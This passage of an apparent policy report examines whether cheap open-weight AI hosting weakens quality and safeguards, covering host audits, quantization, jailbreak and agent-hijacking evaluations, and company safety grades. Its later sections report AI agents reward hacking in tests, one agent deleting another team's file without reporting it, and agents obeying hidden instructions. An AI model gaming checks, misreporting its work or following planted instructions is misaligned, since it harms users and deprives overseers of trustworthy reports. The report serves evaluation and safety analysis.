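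This works only if customers find it hard to switch. If they could switch freely, Tsoy notes, providers would cut prices until none of them earned anything from serving customers, and they would leave the market. Demirer and colleagues found that most companies do nearly all their work on one model, which suggests that switching is at least somewhat hard. It is probably much easier between hosts that sell identical open-weight models.

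Tsoy also considers open-weight models. The option of switching to a free model lowers the provider's fees but doesn't change how the provider trains its own model. But a firm that actually uses the free model gets no extra safety training from a provider and has to do its own. Total safety training is then generally lower than if the firm paid a provider, because nobody does the work that would have helped every firm at once.

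In another appendix, the provider is liable for accidents. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, nothing changes except the fees, because the provider charges the firms for the risk it takes on. New liability encourages training by making each accident more expensive, but it also discourages training by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra liability mostly reduces how much AI the firms use.

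This analysis assumes that whoever is liable can pay. If a small host could not, it would matter considerably whether the host or a rich developer was liable.

### Thin margins or demanding customers

One view of commoditization is that it leaves margins too thin to fund safety work. The other is that business customers will insist on safety because accidents cost them money. Tsoy's results support the second view more than the first, but they depend on the assumption that customers know, before they agree on a fee, how much safety training the provider has done. The equivalent assumption did not hold in the drug market.

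Hospitals and pharmacies are business customers too, yet they mostly bought the cheapest version of a drug. AI customers can more easily catch faults that show up quickly, such as a chatbot that invents refund rules. But a provider that saved money on defences against a rare kind of attack would lose no sales until an attack succeeded.

Thin margins don't necessarily stop a company from investing in safety, because it can borrow to pay for work that earns back its cost. Low margins are more dangerous if the company can't raise money or its customers can't see the quality of what they're buying. Anthropic is clearly not short of money, but a small host might be. Rose found that low profits were linked to accidents mainly at smaller airlines, which is a reason to worry more about small companies than large ones.

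Some evidence suggests that business buyers want more than a low price. Sacra reports that US hosts such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data. The premium for closed models may also partly reflect trust or reliability, but nobody has separated this from better performance on tasks that the standard tests don't cover. These features protect the customer, so demand for them is only weak evidence that anyone will pay for safeguards that protect other people.

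Tsoy's model leaves out most harm of that kind. It covers accidents that hurt the firm itself, through fines or a damaged reputation, and excludes catastrophic risks. The basic measure of welfare also leaves out uncompensated harm to consumers. When Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, the best level of training usually rises if training can prevent most of the harm, so the competing firms, which appear to overspend, could be spending too little.

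The incentive to pay for safety is probably weakest for a developer that gives its model weights away. It can't charge other hosts for making the model safer, although it may still care about its reputation or sell access to the model itself. A large customer such as Cursor can do its own training and has a brand to protect, but a small company that rents the model from the cheapest host may do no safety training, and the host has little reason to do any either.

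## One open-weight model, many hosts: the Kimi case

A company that rents an open-weight model from the cheapest host may get a worse version. Every host downloads the same weights, but each decides how to store them, what software to run and which settings to use. The customer sees only the text that comes back. Hosts of Kimi K2, a predecessor of Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave such different results that Moonshot began testing the hosts publicly.

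### How the same weights give different answers

Quantization saves a host money by storing the weights less precisely. Developers often publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. A 4-bit number can take only 16, so the host has to round each weight. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion weights needs about half a terabyte of memory instead of two, so the host needs fewer machines and reads less data for each answer.

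Rounding doesn't always do much harm. According to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi K2.6*, the company releases K2.6 and the earlier K2 Thinking in 4-bit form, so a host that runs them that way is following the maker's design.

In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Seven files solved almost none of 164 programming tasks. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion parameters. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights and got identical results, which shows that the files were made according to the procedure and not corrupted afterward. Adding a calibration step, which uses sample text to determine which rounding errors matter most, raised three versions of one model from no tasks solved to between 76 and 113. The library documented no test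 of whether its files worked.

A host can also answer with a smaller or older model while charging for the advertised one. If it does this for only a tenth of requests, customers will have trouble noticing.

Other faults, such as a wrong template or wrong sampling settings, save the host little or no money. A template converts a conversation into the format used in the model's training, with markers that show who is speaking, and a wrong one makes the model's output worse. Sampling settings such as temperature control how often the model picks a less likely word. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that a host that charges by the token makes no extra profit by changing these settings or making the model reason less.

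| Change | Likely effect | Does it save the host money? |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser number format | Small errors that build up in long answers | Yes |
| Cheaper model for some or all requests | Weaker answers | Yes |
| Shorter answers or less reasoning | Failures on hard problems | Only if customers pay a flat fee |
| Wrong template | Ignored instructions, broken tool calls | No, usually a mistake |
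| Wrong sampling settings | Erratic or repetitive answers | No, usually a mistake |

Outsiders often can't tell whether a host's poor results come from a mistake or a deliberate saving. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the same mathematics problems to different hosts' versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports typical scores ranging from 93.3 per cent at several hosts to 36.7 per cent at CompactifAI, which openly sells compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80 per cent. Its version reasoned less than customers had asked for, which might have been a way to save money, but a Microsoft employee explained that old software was ignoring the reasoning setting. Microsoft fixed the problem, and Azure's score rose to 93.3 per cent within days.

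### Moonshot tests its rivals

Kimi K2's selling point was its ability to work as an agent, which depends on tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for another program to do something, such as search the web. If a weather tool needs a city and a date, a call without the date fails.

Users complained to Moonshot AI that Kimi K2's tool calls were unreliable, and the company found large differences between hosts. In 2025 it published the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the host's version calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does, and what share of the host's calls have the correct form.

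The table shows the second measure for hosts that offered both models Moonshot tested on 15 November 2025. It also includes vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many hosts use to run models.

| Host or software | Valid tool calls, K2 0905 | Valid tool calls, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
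| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |

These differences matter a great deal for agents. If a task needs ten tool calls and each has a 72 per cent chance of being valid, all ten will be valid less than 4 per cent of the time. If each has a 99.8 per cent chance, all ten will be valid 98 per cent of the time. Agents can retry a failed call, so the practical gap is smaller.

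A host's name is a poor guide to its quality, since DeepInfra scored perfectly on one model and near the bottom on the other. The weaker hosts scored much like the free software. AtlasCloud, for example, was within one percentage point of SGLang on both models. This suggests that several hosts had installed a standard program and added little to it, which is inexpensive and not fraudulent.

The first measure showed different problems. Chutes' version of K2 Thinking made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 from Moonshot's. Judging by its score, it called a tool nearly every time Moonshot's version did, and on most of the other requests too. Nebius' version of K2 0905 made 644 calls, compared with 1,274 from Moonshot's, and appears to have missed about three in five of the calls it should have made.

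This measure is noisy because the model is partly random. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service scored only about 76 per cent for K2 Thinking and 84 per cent for K2 0905 when compared with its reference results, on a scale that combines missed and unnecessary calls. Moonshot therefore accepted any host that scored at least 73 per cent for K2 Thinking and 80 per cent for K2 0905. Two hosts scored below the threshold for each model.

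### Whose mistake it was

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer running K2 0905 on vLLM traced the tool-call failures one by one. At first, only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with more than 1,200 on Moonshot's service.

The main fault was that prompts lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. K2's template added this marker only when instructed to, but it didn't declare the instruction in the usual way, so vLLM's security rules discarded it. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model often just continued the text. A second fault turned empty messages into stray code inside the prompt. A third made vLLM reject tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

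Moonshot corrected its template, and the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that stops the model from producing invalid calls like these. The service also cleans up labels from earlier in the conversation, but hosts that downloaded the weights got neither feature.

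Some of the poor results came from Moonshot's own files, and others from comparing a model without extra protection to one that had it. Generic drug manufacturers have a similar problem when a patent discloses the molecule but not everything the original company learned about making it. Moonshot has since advised hosts to add their own checks.

### The 2026 verifier and Moonshot's interest

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users kept reporting strange scores on standard tests. Wrong sampling settings caused many of these, so Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones. But it still found widespread differences between its service and other companies' services.

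The new verifier first checks that a host enforces the correct settings. It then tests how well the hosted model reads text in images, answers questions about pictures, solves mathematics problems, calls tools and writes code. The mathematics problems require very long answers, which reveal quantization damage that shorter tests miss. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before release, and plans a public ranking.

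Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so a bad result for another host helps its own sales. Moonshot AI's newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes the verifier and the company's own service together. Moonshot also chose the questions and the pass mark, and it judges other hosts against its own service.

But anyone can check much of the work, because Moonshot published the testing program and half of the 2025 questions. Some outside companies have taken up the idea. NVIDIA used the newer verifier to evaluate its version of Kimi K2.5, and Artificial Analysis' comparison of hosts for Kimi K3, the 2026 model, includes an accuracy index measured against a reference service. Users also complained. In a Hacker News discussion started by Alifatisk, one commenter said that 20 to 30 per cent of attempted tool calls on Amazon's version of Kimi silently ended the conversation.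 This is one anonymous comment, but its author had no obvious reason to promote Moonshot.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Moonshot's tests measure how well a host's version performs certain tasks, while model equality testing is a more general check of whether the host's answers could have come from the original model.

Suppose an auditor asks the original model five times for a random number between 1 and 100 and gets 42, 42, 42, 42 and 57. The host's version gives 37, 37, 37, 37 and 57. Two answers from the same source match 60 per cent of the time, while answers from different sources match only 4 per cent of the time. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the auditor pools the ten answers and splits them into two groups of five in every possible way. Only 4 of the 252 splits, or 1.6 per cent, produce a gap this large, so the two versions probably differ.

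*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this idea to longer passages. These almost never match exactly, so the test counted the positions at which their characters matched. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it typically detected a known change, such as quantization, 77 per cent of the time.

In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one host's version of one model. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Only two of the nine hosts disclosed any change that might affect the answers. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the researchers say no host saw the results before publication.

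This early finding showed that undisclosed differences were common, but different answers aren't always worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and accuracy on programming tasks.

Zhang and colleagues later compared several hosts of one open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour, and applied a stricter standard. In 10 of 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model, the answers differed more than those of some different models. Bruckner stresses that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain these differences. Even OpenAI's GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through Azure and through OpenAI's own service.

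If nearly every pair of hosts differs, a test that detects any difference is too sensitive to identify hosts that cheat. An auditor needs to distinguish harmless variation from a swapped model.

### A test that allows for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes such a test. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and measures how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. If the host runs the advertised model with different settings, all the answers tend to become a little more or less surprising, so the auditor adjusts the temperature to cancel the overall shift. An answer from another model should still stand out.

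The auditor then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising. Before the audit, the researchers ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and counted how many such answers each produced by chance. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, for example, they allowed up to five in 200.

Mei and colleagues first tried the test on 26 endpoints they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent, and 23 of the 26 endpoints stayed below 1 per cent. The researchers classified hosts as honest based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check of whether they applied the temperature setting, so the sample could have included a dishonest host.

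To measure how well the test detects substitution, they mixed answers from six cheaper or older models with genuine ones. The table shows how often the test caught a host that used another model for 10 per cent of 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Model swapped in | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
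| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test worked very well except against Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. On long answers from the developer's version of Qwen3.6-27B, it caught at most 7 per cent of cheats, even when a quarter of the answers were false. The two releases have the same number of parameters and probably cost about the same to run, so this swap, the hardest to detect, may also be one of the least profitable.

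An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and used two to eight minutes of computing time on one specialised chip. But the detection rates are for swaps the researchers simulated, and real cheating may differ.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters if cheating is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 endpoints cheat and an audit catches all five. With a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, it would also flag about seven honest endpoints; at 1 per cent, it would flag about one. A failed audit therefore justifies testing again and asking the host for an explanation, but it is weak grounds for accusing the host of fraud.

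### Honest confusion and deliberate evasion

Because API-TAIL allows for honest variation, it can miss coarse quantization. Mei and colleagues counted some 4-bit versions as legitimate, and the 4-bit endpoints they tested nearly always passed on short answers. On long answers, the test sometimes flagged 4-bit endpoints serving Gemma but not those serving Qwen. API-TAIL is designed to detect swapped models, so a customer who objects to coarse quantization needs another test.

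The researchers also had to decide which settings were acceptable. One host openly adds its own instructions to every conversation, and the test flagged it in 79 to 99 per cent of audits. The developer of Qwen applies a setting that discourages repetition. Without an allowance for that setting, the test would have flagged the developer's own service 27 per cent of the time on short answers.

A dishonest host could try to recognise audit requests and send only those to the genuine model, much as a drug factory benefits from notice of an inspection. Moonshot has published half of its questions, which makes audits that use them easier to recognise. Auditors can reword their prompts or use ordinary conversations. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test designed to avoid recognisable patterns for this reason. Mei and colleagues also used natural prompts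 and collected one answer to each, which should look like normal traffic.

A more determined host could train a cheap model to imitate the answers an auditor looks for. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that a weaker model can fool fingerprinting tests in this way. Bruckner argues that imitating the original model across unlimited everyday questions would come close to running it, which would remove most of the saving. That seems plausible for a broad test, but less so for a narrow one based on random numbers.

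Many sellers don't seem to attempt evasion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Zhang and colleagues report that about 46 per cent of the endpoints in that study failed an identity check, and that one sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open-weight model. These resellers are a different group from Kimi's established hosts, so their failure rate is weak evidence about Fireworks or Together.

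### Whether safeguards suffer too

A host's changes could make a model less safe as well as less accurate. The direct evidence is about quantization. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 426 harmful requests. The 16-bit version complied with 36 per cent and the 4-bit version with 44 per cent.

Other results vary. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) finds earlier studies inconclusive for the usual method, which rounds the weights of a finished model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization usually weakens safety but can also make a model refuse more often. Safety seems to vary more across quantization methods in small models than in larger ones, so the result for Qwen3-4B may not apply to Kimi, which is far larger.

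Ordinary quality tests may not show a customer that quantization has removed a model's safeguards. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes research in which quantization removed safeguards while the model still predicted text well.

Refusals also vary without any change to the weights. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that 7 to 12 per cent of harmful prompts gave highly unstable results, with the same model refusing on some attempts and complying on others. An auditor who sends each harmful prompt to each host only once could mistake this variation for a difference between hosts.

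Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers quantized themselves. It shows that a host could weaken safeguards by cutting costs, but not how often commercial hosts have done so. Moonshot's verifiers don't measure refusals, but they could, because an auditor can choose which questions to ask. *Real Money, Fake Models* included harmful requests when it compared three shadow APIs with the official models.

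### A generic that outsiders can test

Hosts of an open-weight model all offer the same model, much as generic manufacturers offer the same drug, and buyers can't see how well each host runs it or each manufacturer makes it. But checking a host is far cheaper than inspecting a drug factory. An FDA inspector may need a visa, a translator and two weeks in India to inspect one factory. For less than a dollar, an auditor posing as an ordinary customer can buy 200 answers from a host without leaving home and compare them with the original model. The auditor also knows which host supplied the answers, whereas patients and even researchers struggle to find out which factory made a tablet.

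Frequent testing could deter hosts from cutting quality even at very low margins. In the earlier example, a seller could cut its cost from 1.00 to 0.80 by reducing quality. If a weekly audit had an even chance of catching a host that did this, and interest were 10 per cent a year, the quality-assuring price would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent above cost. This assumes that customers hear about a failed audit and leave.

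There are signs that some would. According to DeepInfra, itself a host, the marketplace OpenRouter lists more than 15 hosts for Kimi K3 and lets customers send requests to the hosts with the most accurate tool calls. American pharmacies offer patients nothing comparable. But publicity alone has had mixed results. Azure and another host, Groq, improved soon after Artificial Analysis published its gpt-oss scores, while Amazon's score fell from 83 to 80 per cent.

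An audit also covers only the day and the questions the auditor chose. A host can change its software the next day, much as a factory can make a bad batch after a good one. And just as tablets with the right dose were found to contain nitrosamines, a version of Kimi that makes perfect tool calls could still refuse fewer dangerous requests than the original. Customers would have little reason to complain about fewer refusals, and some might prefer them.

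## Safeguards in open-weight and low-priced models compared with the leading closed ones

A host can run an open-weight model perfectly and still deliver only the safeguards that the model's developer built. Government and private testers have found that leading closed models usually have better safeguards than open-weight ones, but some open models resist certain attacks well, and a few closed models do worse than most open ones.

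These tests often use two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model answers something it would normally refuse, and it mostly endangers people other than the customer. In agent hijacking, which mostly harms the customer, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and a model working as an agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

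The most detailed comparison is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Because hosting services can introduce faults, CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and checked that its copy reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

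For the hijacking test, CAISI built a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents. It combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions for them. For each combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks in a practice round and used the most effective one in the real test. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. But known attacks are probably the easiest to train a model against, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

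| What CAISI tested | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Known hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| New hijacking attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US ones |
| Openly malicious cyber questions | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building software exploits as an agent | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |

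In cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions that had a clearly malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Security professionals build exploits to test their own systems, so the task alone doesn't show whether the user means harm. A safeguard that works only when users reveal a malicious purpose will stop few serious attackers.

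In the biology test, CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The scores therefore show how often the safeguards failed to stop an answer, but not how useful the answer would have been.

The comparison with US models also involved different sets of safeguards. Developers of closed models usually train the model to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters on their own servers to check requests and answers. CAISI tested the US models with both safeguards, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloads it would get it. This is a fair comparison of the protection each product offers, but it doesn't prove that Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

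A closed model's safeguards can also appear weak when its filters are off. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without filters rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests, while the versions with full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

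### Kimi K3 and the earlier DeepSeek results

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2, and planned to release the weights within days. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it with CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. The testers looked only at cyber tasks and gave no refusal rates, so this finding is much narrower than the one for GLM-5.2.

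Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 at these tasks, scoring 32 per cent on a test of exploit building compared with 24 per cent. The simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

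The testers measured the US models' abilities with the filters off. Ordinary users can't turn those filters off, but anyone can use Kimi K3's full abilities. A weaker open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed model that blocks the attack.

Open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had much weaker safeguards than leading US models in a 2025 evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents running on leading US models. With a common jailbreak, the same model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

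CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore has some interest in finding faults in Chinese models, which makes its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking more convincing. The two models were tested differently, so the change from one year to the next is hard to measure, but open-weight models clearly don't have to perform as badly as DeepSeek did in 2025.

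### Grades for companies

CAISI tests models, whereas the AI Safety Index grades how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the six areas.

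| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

A company's grade is a poor guide to how safe a particular model is. Only four of the 37 indicators are test scores for models. The rest cover matters such as whistleblower protection, outside testing and published plans for managing risk. The four scores belong to the "current harms" area, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both release open-weight models, did better than Meta. That area also covers lawsuits and other incidents, which lowered Meta's grade.

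The reviewers relied mostly on public information, so they could not always tell a careless company from a secretive one. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those views may have made the grades harsh overall, but they explain the differences between companies less well.

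Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. The criticism is fair for at least one indicator, on which companies score higher if they prevent customers from removing safeguards by further training. A company that releases its weights can hardly prevent that. But it can still publish a safety framework, and the reviewers found that Mistral had none.

### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, says models can learn this in training if developers accidentally reward unintended solutions. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting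 it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 such scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
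| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Closed | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models did much worse than the leaders, but the two worst models were closed. The best open-weight model cheated less often than at least two versions of Gemini 4. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers with cheating rates above 10 per cent. The estimates are imprecise, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

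Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers and is building more benchmarks with Nvidia. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The results don't suggest that it favours Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November.

Other tests produce different rankings. In Gray Swan's hijacking benchmark, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Attackers given 15 attempts at Nemotron succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time.

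Models from the leading companies also cheat more in some settings than the table suggests. In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the models tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs, for example by searching the internet for the answers. UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats the results as minimum estimates because this monitor can miss cases. UK AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is.

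### Whether price explains the differences

The fairest way to test whether price affects safeguards is to compare a cheap model with an expensive one from the same company, since the two share a country and a safety team. OpenAI's two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, allow this comparison. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10. Gray Swan tested both models for cheating and for resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons.

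| Test | Astra | Sol, at a quarter of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Sol did slightly worse on all three. But it did far better than some other companies' models, so a low price doesn't rule out good safeguards.

Google's results seem to support the price explanation more, although the two models compared also belong to different generations. The low-priced Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, nearly eight times as often as the later Gemini 4 Neon. Flash is a capable model. The AI company Vellum reports that it came within 0.3 percentage points of Claude Opus 5 on a difficult programming test, at a fraction of the cost. But a new generation can make a large difference by itself, as Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1 per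 cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5.

Comparing two models from one company also can't show what a company that sold only cheap models would do, because Sol can benefit from safety research that OpenAI's other sales help pay for. Finding that out requires comparing different companies, where much else varies along with the price.

DeepSeek's models were not always cheaper in practice. In the 2025 evaluation, one of the US models cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance. DeepSeek's customers therefore did not necessarily pay less in exchange for weaker safeguards.

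A company's wealth doesn't reliably predict the strength of its safeguards either. xAI is well funded and keeps Grok 4.7 closed, but the index's reviewers gave it an F and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta got a D+, and Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, made the model that was easiest to break. Z.ai earned only $105 million in revenue in 2025, a small fraction of Anthropic's, but investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, so it could probably afford to write a safety framework.

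Older test scores show the same overlap between open and closed models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where 1 is the best. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, about the same as Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.65. DeepSeek's open R1 scored 0.47, ahead of xAI's closed Grok-4 at 0.40.

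Law and country explain some of the pattern in the index. The five companies with published safety frameworks are all American or American-owned, and they published or updated them as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The three Chinese companies had no published frameworks, and the reviewers thought these companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. But Mistral, which is French, had none either, so strict local rules were evidently not enough to make a company publish one.

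A company's aims probably also matter. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, while Nvidia mainly sells chips and may gain little from making its models harder to misuse. GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, which harms customers, but less well on exploits and biology, which endanger others. We would expect this result if companies build the safeguards their customers want, but the failure of Nvidia's Nemotron against hijacking doesn't fit that explanation.

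Price is therefore a weak explanation for the differences in safeguards seen so far. The developer's choices and the rules it has to follow matter more. Thin margins could still influence those choices, but no comparison here separates the effect of margins from that of other differences between the companies.

### Promises to pause

The leading companies have also weakened some of their safety promises despite strong sales. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, even if competitors carried on. According to the index, all four have now weakened or abandoned that commitment. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements in response to competitors.

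Low prices can't easily explain this, but competition may. The fear of losing customers, which keeps a seller honest in Klein and Leffler's theory, can also discourage a company from pausing. If customers move to whoever has the best model, a company that pauses will lose them as surely as one caught in a scandal, and the higher its profits, the more the pause will cost.

The companies can argue that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone, because less careful ones would take the lead. That is a reasonable argument for coordinating a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause that their rivals also join, but they left open what would trigger it and who would decide. The index's reviewers warn that if each company relaxes its rules whenever a rival does, they could all end up with very weak rules. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in a comment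 published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026).

### The case against open weights

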